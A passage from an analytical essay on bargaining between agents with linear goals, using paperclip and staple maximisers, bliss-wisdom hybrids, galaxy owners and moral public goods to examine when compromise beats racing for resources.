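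Nalebuff objects instead that Nash's conditions can give one answer when the parties talk about gains and another when they talk about sacrifices. In his example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe wants only two-thirds. Nash's solution gives them half each. But if the same four conditions are applied to what each person gives up compared with the best they could hope for, Abe gets a third and Bea gets two-thirds. Each would naturally favour the way of talking that gives them more. Kalai and Smorodinsky propose giving each person the same percentage of what they want. Abe would then get 40 per cent of the broccoli and Bea 60 per cent, which is 60 per cent of what each wants.

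Nalebuff shows that, if one weakens Nash's fourth condition, any efficient rule that gives the same answer from both points of view must choose a deal between two limits. One is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The other is the deal that maximises the sum of the two sides' gains, each measured as a fraction of the largest gain that side could hope for. With these numbers, the second limit is to make only nested pairs, so all such rules give 250 to 257 paperclips and 214 to 250 staples. The choice of rule matters less here than the choice to bargain rather than race, which gains one side at least 50 paperclips and the other at least 114 staples.

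Armstrong's *Gains from trade* criticises both solutions. In his view, a product of utilities makes no intrinsic sense, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky pursuit of fairness generally lowers what an agent can expect over many encounters. He would rather rescale the two utilities and maximise their sum. This worked badly on the straight frontier of the plain metal case, but nested pairs put a corner in the frontier, and any weight on paperclips between a fifth of the weight on staples and five times that weight now leads to 250 of each. Tomasik's weights of 2 and 1, which would have led a joint machine to make no staples, give 750 for nested pairs and only 600 for 300 plain paperclips, so the staple maker could now safely hand its metal to a machine with those weights.

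### Does the staple maker have leverage?

Tomasik assumes in his nested design that paperclips fit inside staples but not the reverse, and infers that the staple maker has extra bargaining leverage. It can offer, in return for more than a third of the resources, to put paperclips inside its staples, which it wouldn't do by default. *Gains from trade* distinguishes offers from threats by comparing them with the default. By that standard this is an offer, since it improves on what would otherwise happen.

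But the paperclip maker can make the same offer in reverse, even though the staple is on the outside. The object contains both a staple and a paperclip, and a paperclip maximiser that knows the design can produce it as well as anyone. It too wouldn't make it by default, because wrapping its paperclips in staples would reduce their number from 300 to 250. It can therefore ask for more than two-thirds of the metal in return for adding the staples.

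The staple maker gains more from the Nash solution, 150 items against 50, because it is weaker and so has a lower fallback. If the odds were 2 to 1 in the staple maker's favour, the fallback would be 100 paperclips and 200 staples. The Nash solution would still be 250 of each, so the paperclip maker would gain 150 and the staple maker 50. The design would still have the paperclip on the inside.

Suppose instead that only the staple maker has the tools to make nested pairs. Both bargaining rules still give the same answers, because they depend only on the possible deals and the fallback, and those stay the same. The same deals remain possible because the paperclip maker can hand over its metal and receive the paperclips. The fallback is unchanged because neither agent would make nested pairs after winning the race. The gain requires the paperclip maker's consent as well as the staple maker's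 tools.

Secrecy could help the staple maker more. A paperclip maker that doesn't know about the nested design expects to gain nothing from any deal, so it might accept a promise of 201 paperclips, which would leave the staple maker with nearly 260 staples. But the promise gives the secret away, because a staple maker with only plain items would lose by offering that much. A careful paperclip maker would ask how this one could offer it.

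Competition is another source of leverage when more than two agents bargain. A staple maker that deals with both a green lover and a blue lover can make its staples in the colour of whichever offers more metal, and each colour lover would accept a small gain rather than lose the staples to its rival. The staple maker has this advantage because independence is not transitive, so its goal can be independent of both colour lovers' goals even though those two goals conflict.

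Whether the paperclip maker can produce nested pairs itself matters mostly for its security. If it hands all its metal to the staple maker, the staple maker could leave out the paperclips and make 300 staples instead of 250. If both have the tools, each can keep its own share of the metal and make pairs from it, about 167 from the paperclip maker's 200 kg and 83 from the staple maker's 100 kg. Each then has a smaller temptation to cheat:

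| | Staple maker nests | Staple maker makes plain staples |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker nests | 250 paperclips, 250 staples | 167 paperclips, 267 staples |
| Paperclip maker makes plain paperclips | 283 paperclips, 83 staples | 200 paperclips, 100 staples |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. Tomasik is hopeful about repeated dilemmas, citing Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which the successful strategies began by cooperating and cheated back each time the other player cheated. The two maximisers could make their dilemma repeat by working through the metal a few kilograms at a time, each stopping as soon as the other stops. But the metal will run out, and on the last batch neither has anything to lose by cheating. If both foresaw this, they might cheat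 on the batch before it as well, and so on back to the first, so they would be safer with a contract that somebody else could enforce.

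## Combining bliss with wisdom under extreme optimisation

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse take their own example of a hybrid good from ethics. Hedonists care only about bliss. People who hold an objective list theory, on which some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys them, might care mainly about wisdom. The two groups might agree to create one society whose members are very blissful and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when one view's best use of them is mostly worthless on the other.

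The example also works for linear goals. Suppose a mind with both qualities produces, per unit of energy, 90 per cent as much bliss and 90 per cent as much wisdom as the best specialised minds. Its relative yields add up to 1.8, well above the 1 that a hybrid must exceed.

### Where the gain would come from

A simple model of energy use shows how a mind could score so well on both counts. Suppose that any mind needs 8 units of energy to run, and that bliss and wisdom each require 1 more. With 90 units, one could run 10 blissful minds, 10 wise minds, or 9 minds that are both. The relative yields of bliss and wisdom are therefore both 0.9.

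In general, if the shared cost is *c* and the extra costs of bliss and wisdom are *b* and *w*, then

r + s = 1 + c/(c + b + w)

As with nested paperclips and staples, the excess over 1 is the fraction of the joint cost that serves both goals.

This may be why the example seems so plausible. In humans, happiness and wisdom require mostly the same resources, since a wise and happy person needs hardly more food and housing than a person who is only happy. It is much less clear how large this overlap would be for minds designed from scratch to produce a single thing.

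### Highly particular optima

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many linear goals are resource-compatible. They argue that if the most resource-efficient way to produce value is "highly particular" on each view, a compromise is unlikely to give either side much more than it would get by keeping its own resources. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), they give a reason to expect this. On a hedonistic version of total utilitarianism, the beings that experience the most joy per unit of resource probably experience far more than almost any others. They call a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, and *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's companion essay, concludes that most plausible views are fussy.

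Advanced technology makes fussiness matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that hedonists and people who value the satisfaction of preferences now agree about a great deal. Both favour good health, for example, because it helps with their goals, though neither group values it for its own sake. Once everyone is healthy and technology allows people to pursue each goal directly, the two groups want different things. A life optimised for pleasure might resemble an undifferentiated state of bliss, with few meaningful preferences left to satisfy. Wisdom could suffer too, since a wise mind presumably has to notice when something is wrong.

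The numbers below illustrate how progress could ruin a good hybrid. They show how many units of bliss or wisdom a unit of energy produces.

| | Best specialised design | Energy split equally | Hybrid | Sum of relative yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 50 of each | 90 of each | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Specialised designs improve tenfold | 1,000 | 500 of each | 90 of each | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 |
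| Hybrid also improves fivefold | 1,000 | 500 of each | 450 of each | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 |
| Hybrid also improves tenfold | 1,000 | 500 of each | 900 of each | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

In the second row, the hybrid is as good as before, but both groups would now do much better by splitting the energy and building separate minds. Progress on one side alone could cause this. If only the specialised bliss design improved tenfold, the sum would be 0.09 + 0.9 = 0.99, which just fails the test.

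But engineers would improve the hybrid too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that an enormous number of superintelligent delegates would have plenty of time to look for arrangements that benefit both sides. If the specialised designs improve tenfold, the hybrid stays worthwhile as long as it improves more than about 5.6-fold. The sum would fall as low as 0.18 only if nobody redesigned the hybrid, because putting a small bliss machine and a small wisdom machine in the same casing already gives a sum of 1.

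How well the hybrid does depends on which costs the engineers cut. If they cut all three costs in the model by 90 per cent, the relative yields stay at 0.9. If they cut only the shared cost, from 8 units to 0.1, with the others still at 1, a blissful mind needs 1.1 units and a joint mind needs 2.1. Each relative yield is then about 0.52, and they sum to only 1.05. A hedonist has reason to remove whatever doesn't contribute to bliss, including memory and a sense of self if bliss is possible without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubt is therefore strongest if the most efficient way to produce bliss needs very little of what wisdom needs, and nobody knows whether it does.

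### How rare good hybrids might be

A hybrid can pass the test only if it gives at least one side more than half of the best possible yield. A footnote to the Forethought essay suggests that few designs do. It cites an argument that value per unit of cost probably has a fat-tailed distribution, with a few extreme cases far above the rest, so the vast majority of experiences are less than half as cost-effective as the best ones.

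Whether a good hybrid exists depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. Imagine a million possible designs for a mind, each with unrelated scores for bliss and wisdom. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 10,000 designs score above 90 on both, and a good hybrid is easy to find. Suppose instead that, on each measure, one design in ten scores above 10, one in a hundred scores above 100, and so on, up to a single design that scores about a million. Only about ten designs then score above 100,000 for bliss, and about ten for wisdom. The chance that at least one design does both is roughly 1 in 10,000. Without such a design, no hybrid can have relative yields that add up to much more than 1.1.

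This calculation supports MacAskill and Moorhouse, but it assumes that the two scores are unrelated. They would be related if bliss and wisdom both needed, say, a fast and reliable memory. The calculation also assumes that designs are picked at random, whereas engineers can start with a good design for one goal and look for changes that help the other.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, so that doing badly on one loses most of the value. Carl Shulman, commenting on their summary, objected that if value were that fragile, fixing one factor would not prevent extreme failure, because people would get many others wrong. MacAskill replied that this would be true with 100 factors, but perhaps not with five.

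The number of factors also matters for hybrids. Suppose a hybrid reaches 90 per cent of the ideal on every factor that either side cares about. With five factors, each side gets 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent of its maximum, and the hybrid passes. With seven, each gets about 48 per cent and the hybrid fails. With 100, each gets less than 0.01 per cent. A hybrid that scores highly on every factor could therefore be a poor compromise if there are many factors and they multiply.

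### Similar goals

MacAskill and Moorhouse think similar goals may be harder to combine than dissimilar ones. In their example, Annie and Bob both value spiritual worship but disagree about which deity to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that nobody can worship two deities at once, so they have no hybrid activity to invest in. Either of them would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia. Annie might, for instance, hold her services in a forest that Claudia wants to preserve.

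Annie and Bob are much like two people who want staples in different colours. They could still share a temple by using it on different days, which would save the cost of a second building. But this works only if the temple would otherwise be empty for part of the week. If both wanted as much worship as possible, each could fill a temple day and night, and sharing would save nothing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both come to accept classical utilitarianism. To want the same future, these two hedonists would still have to agree on which sizes and types of brain produce pleasure most efficiently, and on which experiences are best. Research might settle the question about brains, which is largely factual. The question about experiences is harder, particularly if there are no objective moral facts, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume here. They quote the philosopher Derek Parfit,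 who compared the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality that they all share.

One possible answer is that the best experience is whichever one most attracts the mind that has it. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this interesting but insufficient, because many people already value experiences that they don't otherwise find attractive, such as ones outside their comfort zone.

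A small disagreement matters more when value falls quickly with distance from the ideal. Suppose two equally strong hedonists disagree about how calm or exciting the best experience is, and their ideals are ten steps apart on some scale. They could race for all the resources, or agree to create the experience halfway between their ideals.

- If each step away from the ideal loses 5 per cent of the maximum value, each hedonist gets 100 per cent after winning and 50 per cent after losing, an average of 75. The halfway experience is also worth 75 to each, so the compromise gains them nothing.
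- If value falls slowly at first, with a loss of 12.5 per cent at five steps and 50 per cent at ten, the race is again worth 75. The halfway experience is worth 87.5, so both gain.
- If value halves with each step, the race is worth about 50 and the halfway experience about 3.

Similar goals can therefore leave little to trade for two reasons. If value falls steadily with each step away from their ideals, the hedonists have little need of a deal, because each does fairly well even when the other wins. If it halves at every step, they would like a compromise, but a blend of their ideals is almost worthless to both. MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about linear goals concerns the second kind of case.

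### Slightly different goals under strong optimisation

Carlsmith discusses why value might fall so steeply in another essay from his series on otherness and control. He quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if one had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to alter it, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. He then asks whether classical utilitarians might split, after enough reflection, into groups with slightly different conceptions of optimal pleasure. One group would want "hedonium-1" and another "hedonium-2", and each might regard the other as little better than a paperclip maximiser.

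The argument he considers is called "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Two goals may rank familiar options in nearly the same way, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of options, where the two rankings may be unrelated. If so, the best option for one goal is, on average, no better for the other than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing by the standards of most goals.

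Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger making that journey can take any of them, but the lines later separate and end at opposite sides of the map. Moral systems likewise all support giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people developed them to fit such familiar cases. They may have wildly different implications for someone with the power to rearrange galaxies.

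Carlsmith says that the argument is not airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the two rankings differ. He mentions the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly wrong values are quite specific, such as a future without boredom, one without contact with reality and one without consciousness. Showing that these changes are disastrous doesn't show that most small changes would be. Carlsmith also thinks that a great many humans, given such power, would create a future far better than paperclips.

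The argument also compares what one agent would build if it controlled everything with what another agent wants, which doesn't settle whether the two could compromise. The best staples for a pure staple maker are unpainted, and the best green objects for a pure colour lover are not staples, so each agent's favourite product is worthless to the other. Yet green staples are nearly ideal for both. Ruling out a hybrid would require showing that every design that serves one goal well serves the other badly. Carlsmith doesn't claim this, and he allows that AIs with different goals might strike mutually beneficial deals.

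MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people's views may drift apart as they reflect, like walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are far apart after 100 miles. This would make human goals harder to combine, but a maximiser's goal doesn't drift, so two maximisers would grow apart only in what they would build.

### Features that stay cheap to combine

Green staples also show that some hybrids survive a great deal of optimisation. Suppose that a staple weighs 1 gram and needs 0.01 grams of paint. Engineers then find a design that weighs 0.1 grams and needs the same amount of paint. The relative yield of staples falls from 99 per cent to 91 per cent. If the colour lover counts kilograms of green material, it still gets the maximum, so the sum is 1.91. Even if the staple shrank to 0.01 grams, the same weight as its paint, the sum would be 1.5.

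The hybrid survives because shape and colour can still be combined with little loss. An optimum can tightly constrain some features and leave others open, but strong optimisation leaves a feature open only if varying it barely affects how well the goal is met. A hedonist who wants the most bliss from each unit of energy will object to any wisdom that uses energy, but might not mind where the blissful minds are or what their hardware looks like from outside. It is unclear whether bliss and wisdom are separable, as colour and shape are, or whether they compete for the same parts of a mind.

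A later Forethought paper, *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), considers a similar pair of goals, held by a hedonist and a lover of freedom who each control a galaxy. The hedonist could make its society freer with little loss of pleasure, and the lover of freedom could make its own more pleasant with little loss of freedom. If each lost 5 per cent of its own galaxy's value by making the change, but gained 80 per cent of a galaxy's value from the other's change, each would end up with the equivalent of 1.75 galaxies.

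According to the paper, such gains are fairly limited when both goals are linear. Even if each side got 99.999 per cent of the possible value from both galaxies, it would only double what it had. Multiplying everyone's value by 100 would require a good that was nearly optimal for 100 different value systems, and according to the paper, such goods probably don't exist in most cases. This claim is less pessimistic than the one in the 2025 essay. The paper rules out enormous gains from hybrids for two parties, which follows from arithmetic, but it doesn't claim that such hybrids are rare.

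A hybrid for 100 value systems could also be well worth making even if it were far from optimal for any of them. If 100 equally powerful agents split their resources, each gets 1 per cent of its maximum. A hybrid that gave each of them 5 per cent would make them all five times better off. The difficulty is finding one that every agent values.

In a reply in the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the essay, Moorhouse wrote that an agent with more potential trading partners might be able to multiply its value further, even if its goal is linear. He added that he hadn't thought this through and could be wrong. His suggestion seems right in at least one respect, because an agent with many potential partners is more likely to find one whose goal combines well with its own.

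*Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends existing liberal institutions in the debate about the far future, including markets, which it expects to keep allocating goods efficiently. Markets could help agents find compatible partners and pay for hybrids that already make technical sense, but they could not make a hybrid worthwhile if both sides would get more by producing separately.

### What counts as a paperclip

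All of these calculations assume that each agent knows exactly what it wants. Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that even the goal of maximising paperclips is radically underspecified. He asks whether staples, C-clamps, paperclips only 20 nanometres long, paperclips so flimsy that they would snap at first use, and paperclips in a computer simulation would count.

The answers determine which hybrids exist. If staples count as paperclips, and a staple takes no more metal than any other paperclip, then every staple is a hybrid good with relative yields of 1 and 1. The paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser would agree to turn all the metal into staples.

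If paperclips 20 nanometres long count, the agent can make an immense number from a gram of metal. An ordinary paperclip nested inside a staple is then worth almost nothing to it, so the nested pair fails the test. But the same definition might allow a different hybrid, a staple made entirely of tiny linked paperclips. This would work only if the linked paperclips were strong enough and the staple maker accepted the result as a staple. It would not work if the staple maker also counted staples 20 nanometres long, because it would then prefer to make the metal into tiny staples.

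Petersen also asks whether an object still counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever use it because the maximiser has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. He notes that the maximiser would be considerably less threatening if its paperclips had to have a reasonable chance of being useful. It would then have to keep some paper and some people, and a happiness maximiser might trade with it to keep those people happy. Without outside influence, it would presumably keep as few people per paperclip as the definition allowed.

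A maximiser can't choose whichever definition makes bargaining easiest, because counting staples when its present goal excludes them would change that goal. Petersen thinks that nobody could program all the details of a complex goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to work some of them out by reasoning. Until it did, neither it nor its partner could calculate the relative yield of a proposed hybrid.

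### Paperclip-shaped computers

A happiness maximiser and a paperclip maximiser might be able to share hardware. If computers can run happy minds, and the happiness maximiser doesn't care what shape the computers are, the two agents could build them out of parts shaped like paperclips. This proposal is conjecture, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose metal is the only scarce resource, an ordinary paperclip weighs 1 gram, and one with working circuits weighs 1.25 grams. The relative yield of paperclips is then 0.8. The hybrid passes the test if a kilogram of it runs more than 20 per cent as many happy minds as a kilogram of the best computer of any shape. Both agents would therefore gain even if the paperclip shape wasted almost four-fifths of the hardware's computing power.

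Whether this is realistic depends partly on how well thin, bent pieces of material can compute. Signals would have to travel along each paperclip and across to its neighbours, while a solid block of circuits might do the same work over much shorter distances. It also depends on how small a paperclip can be. If the lightest acceptable paperclip weighed 0.1 grams and the lightest with working circuits still weighed 1.25 grams, the relative yield of paperclips would fall to 0.08. As computers, these paperclips would then have to be more than 92 per cent as good as the best computers.

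An ordinary paperclip needs no energy once it exists, but a computer needs power for as long as it runs, and the heat may shorten its life. This matters to a maximiser that counts how long each paperclip lasts. If a computing paperclip lasted half as long as an ordinary one and nobody could rebuild it using few resources, the relative yield of 0.8 would drop to 0.4, and the happiness maximiser would need more than 60 per cent of the best computing yield. Energy might also run out before metal does, leaving the happiness maximiser with metal it couldn't use for minds. The paperclip maximiser could then turn that metal into ordinary paperclips without a hybrid.

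The compromise also depends on how each agent defines its goal. The paperclip maximiser might insist on steel, or on wire springy enough to hold paper, and either requirement could rule out the materials that compute best. The happiness maximiser would have to believe that a mind can be happy when its processes are spread over millions of separate pieces of metal. If it thought only living brain tissue could feel anything, it would value a paperclip-shaped computer no more than an ordinary paperclip.

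## A million galaxy owners and a good they all value a little

With two equal parties, a shared product can at most double what linear goals achieve, but this limit rises with the number of parties. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, also describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values both goods linearly, but values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and simulations of the other owners hardly at all.

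Suppose a galaxy full of the shared good is worth 1 unit to each person. A galaxy full of simulations of its owner is then worth 1,000 units to that owner and nothing to anyone else. If everyone acts alone, they all make simulations of themselves and get 1,000 units each. If they all make the shared good, there are a million galaxies of it and each person gets 1,000,000 units.

Economists call this kind of shared good a public good, because everyone who values it benefits from its existence, whoever paid for it. Forethought takes the term "moral public good" from the researcher Paul Christiano. The term covers goods such as the relief of distant poverty, which people want to exist even if they will never use them.

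### Why nobody switches alone

An owner who switches to the shared good gives up 1,000 units and gains 1, whatever the other owners do.

| Owners who make the shared good | Units for each of them | Units for each other owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 999,999 | 999,999 | 1,000,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | – |

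Anyone who makes the shared good could get 999 units more by going back to simulations. This is the free-rider problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes as having the structure of a many-player prisoner's dilemma. The makers of nested paperclips and staples faced the two-player version.

If 1,000 owners all switch, they only break even, but if 1,001 switch, each gains 1 unit. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, a follow-up article, shows that in general, people who value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private good need a group of at least 1/*m* before they will switch to it.

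The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962, in a passage that Forethought quotes. The sight of poverty distressed him, and he benefited equally from its relief whether he or somebody else paid. He thought people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did. Christiano's post *Moral public goods* describes an imaginary kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Every noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but no noble finds it worth giving alone. One reader calculated that if each noble were 10,000 times as rich as a peasant, the nobles would favour taxes of up to 90 per cent.

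### The relative-yield test with many parties

The test for joint production extends to any number of parties. With *N* of them, some design must satisfy

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N > 1

Resources used for the shared good give each galaxy owner 1/1,000 of the value they would get if the same resources ran their preferred simulations. If all million owners devote their galaxies to the shared good, each gets 1,000 times as much value as they would from using only their own galaxy for simulations.

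The deal can work even if the owners value the shared good unequally. Suppose half of them value it at a thousandth of their own simulations and the other half at a ten-millionth. The second half would refuse to give up a whole galaxy each, because even a million galaxies of the shared good would be worth only a tenth of a galaxy of simulations to them. But they could each contribute a ten-thousandth of a galaxy while the first half contribute everything. The pool would then hold 500,050 galaxies, and every owner would get back about 500 times the value of what they contributed. The relative yields also add up to about 500.

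Having many parties weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that the best designs for different goals are too particular to combine. With a million parties, a compromise needs an average yield only just above a millionth, so the relative yields need to add up to just over 1. In the earlier example of a million mind designs with very lopsided scores, a good hybrid for two unrelated goals was unlikely to exist. But if a million parties scored those designs in the same way, the relative yields of a randomly chosen design would add up to about 14. Having many parties would help much less if real goals give most designs a score of exactly zero, which they may.

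Forethought expects shared goods to bring larger gains than hybrids when there are many parties with linear goals. The parties only need to produce whatever best serves their shared values, so they don't have to find a new design each time somebody joins.

### Agents that value only one thing

Each galaxy owner has a strong private value and a weak shared one. A pure paperclip maximiser has no second value, so its term in the sum is zero, and the sum for a million of them is also zero. If a million maximisers each wanted a different object, each object would have a relative yield of 1 for the agent that wanted it and zero for the others, so the sum would be exactly 1, as it was when two maximisers split their metal.

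Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* treats an ordinary private good as the same special case. Nobody else values your bread, so you have no reason to bargain with them over how much of it there should be.

The other owners couldn't gain by trading for the maximiser's cooperation either. It would give up its galaxy only in return for at least a galaxy's worth of paperclips elsewhere, which would take up as much space as the deal had freed.

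The galaxy case therefore shows that linear values alone don't prevent large gains from compromise. An agent that permanently valued happiness a thousandth as much as paperclips would be as rigid as a paperclip maximiser, but could still join the deal. However, this agent values two things, so the example doesn't show that two agents that each value only one thing could gain from compromise.

Pure maximisers can still share a public good if it is a means to what each of them wants. Suppose a million maximisers own a galaxy each and face a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would destroy everything. A project that uses up 10 galaxies would remove the risk. It would save each maximiser an expected hundredth of a galaxy, or a thousandth for each galaxy used. The relative yields again add up to 1,000, even though no two maximisers value the same thing for its own sake. Forethought's 2025 essay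 discusses people's present agreement about health. They may agree mostly because health is a means to their different ends, so their agreement is weak evidence that they will share any ultimate value.

### Paying for the shared good

A natural remedy for free-riding is an assurance contract, which binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. If the contract needs all million signatures, each owner has good reason to sign, because a single refusal would void it. But then one careless or irrational owner can deprive everyone of the gain. A contract that needs only 90 per cent of the owners can take effect despite some refusals, but it gives each owner a reason to refuse and hope that enough others sign.

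Forethought models such a contract by finding the probability of signing that leaves each person indifferent between signing and refusing. With 1,000 people who value the shared good at 1 per cent of their private good, each has about an 89.5 per cent chance of signing, and the contract gets the 900 signatures it needs about a third of the time. For the million galaxy owners, the same equation gives the contract about an 80 per cent chance of success.

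A contract's chance of success depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gain. In another of the paper's examples, 100 million people each value the shared good at 0.001 per cent of their private good. As with the galaxy owners, a successful contract would return 900 times what each signer gave up, but its chance of success under the equation is only about 0.1 per cent. (The paper's text has 0.001 per cent, which appears to be a slip.) The chance is lower because each signature is much less likely to be decisive in a larger group. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody signs.

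Very capable agents might find new ways to free-ride. An owner who expects somebody to organise a contract could alter themselves to stop valuing the shared good. The organiser would then leave them out, since they would refuse to pay, and the others would fund the good without them. Agents usually have reason to protect their goals, but here the change serves the original goal. If every owner did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organiser could announce in advance that the deal will include everyone who ever valued the good, but owners might hurry to change themselves before the announcement.

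Forethought has found no voluntary scheme that reliably avoids these problems, although it has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which owners can see who has already contributed. For now it favours a government that can tax the owners. A tax prevents free-riding, but it also takes resources from owners who place no value on what it funds, such as a paperclip maximiser.

Forethought also discusses owners who treat their own choices as evidence of what similar people will choose. In the galaxy case, such an owner would switch if doing so raised their estimate of every other owner's chance of switching by more than about 0.1 percentage points, because the expected gain from 0.1 per cent of a million galaxies outweighs the 999 units they would lose. Forethought applies this reasoning mainly to agents so far apart that they can never communicate. The reasoning removes the temptation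 to free-ride only for people who accept this way of making decisions and think their choices are correlated with those of enough others.

### Other utility functions

A larger model gives people some needs that are easy to satisfy. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, and each has the utility function

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here *x* is what the person spends on basic goods such as food and shelter, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

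| | Basic goods | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | all the rest | $0 |
| Equal shares, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on simulations always adds 0.025 to a person's utility. Under the agreement, each dollar a person gives to the shared good brings it $10 billion, adding 0.05 to that person's utility. With fewer than 5 billion people, a dollar given this way would add less than 0.025, and they would all keep buying simulations.

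Forethought also tried functions in which the private good, the shared good or both have diminishing returns. An agreement never reduced spending on the shared good, but spreading resources among more people sometimes did. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. Nobody wants more than one galaxy of simulations of themselves, but everyone would choose that galaxy over 100 galaxies of the shared good. A single owner of everything would keep one galaxy and use 999 for the shared good. A hundred owners would keep one each, leaving only 900 for the shared good even with an agreement.

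Agreements make no difference to people who always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each good. Someone who gives a tenth of their galaxy to the shared good will give a tenth whether or not a million others match it. Forethought thinks many people today behave this way, rarely giving a larger share of their income when they learn that charities do more good than they had expected.

Fixed fractions rule out gains only for people who care about their own giving rather than its result, because the formula behind this exception counts only what the person gives. Forethought concedes in a footnote that this is "not really a public good anymore". If people instead cared about the total amount of the shared good, with a utility of log *x* + log *g*, a million galaxy owners without an agreement would devote about one galaxy's worth of resources to it between them, as each relied on the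 others. With an agreement, they would devote half a million galaxies' worth.

### When the shared good is worthless or harmful

If a large enough group will put everything into a good that its members barely value, the choice of good matters a great deal. Forethought worries that people might agree on something worthless, such as leaving vast regions of space untouched, or something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. An outsider might then prefer that the owners had never cooperated and had made their simulations, which are worth at least a little. Forethought doesn't expect this to be the usual outcome, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

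The deal is a Pareto improvement for the people who sign it, but it can leave anyone with opposed values much worse off. If one galaxy owner dislikes the shared good as much as each of the other 999,999 likes it, that owner has 1,000 units without a deal. If the others go ahead, the owner keeps those 1,000 units but loses 999,999 from the shared good.

People may also agree to pool resources for a good that only some of them value, rather than one that everyone values. In an example from Forethought, a nationalist values simulations of himself at 1 per unit of resources, his nation's benefit at 0.01 and a good that everyone shares at 0.0001. In a deal with a billion fellow nationalists, each unit he contributes is worth 10 million to him. In a deal with all 10 billion people, it is worth only 1 million, so he prefers the nationalists. Forethought argues that extremely weak shared values will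 therefore seldom matter. Its author guesses that *m* lies between a millionth and 1, partly because people who valued the universal good any less could probably find a better deal within a smaller group.

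## Dividing planets, stars and galaxies between happy minds and paperclips

Two agents can gain from a compromise even if neither values anything the other makes, as long as they need different resources. In an example from Tomasik, paperclip maximisers race for control of all reachable space against "eudaimonia maximisers", who want to run computer simulations of flourishing minds. Tomasik suggests that they trade planets for stars, since the paperclip maximisers mainly want planets for the iron and carbon to make steel, while the eudaimonia maximisers mainly want stars for the energy to run their simulations.

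### Swapping planets for stars

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a happiness maximiser are racing for 100 planets and 100 stars. A planet yields 10 units of paperclips or 1 of happiness, and a star yields 1 unit of paperclips or 10 of happiness. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the race uses up no resources. The winner can make 1,100 units of its own good, so each side expects 550. Splitting the planets and the stars evenly also gives each side 50 × 10 + 50 × 1 = 550. But if the paperclip maximiser takes all the planets and the happiness maximiser takes all the stars, each gets 1,000.

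The two maximisers gained nothing from splitting their metal because they had only one resource to divide. The linearity of both goals can't explain this alone. In general, agents can gain whenever they can turn one goal's output into the other's at different rates (Treutlein, 2023, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*). After an even split, the paperclip maximiser could provide 10 units of happiness by giving up a star worth 1 unit to it. In return, the happiness maximiser could provide 10 units of paperclips by giving up a planet worth 1 unit to it.

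Both sides can gain from trade even when they prefer the same resource. Suppose a star is worth 10 units to either side, while a planet is worth 5 to the paperclip maximiser and 1 to the happiness maximiser. An even split of 100 stars and 100 planets gives the paperclip maximiser 750 units and the happiness maximiser 550. If the happiness maximiser then trades its 50 planets for 20 stars, the totals rise to 800 and 700.

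Trade can also help when each side needs some of both resources, which is more realistic, since factories need power and simulations need computers. Suppose a batch of paperclips takes 4 units of matter and 1 of energy, a happy mind takes 1 of matter and 4 of energy, and there are 100 units of each resource. If each side gets half of everything, it can make 12.5 of its good before one resource runs out. If the paperclip maximiser then gives the other side 30 units of energy for 30 of matter, each can make 20. A swap would achieve nothing if both goods took matter and energy in the same proportions.

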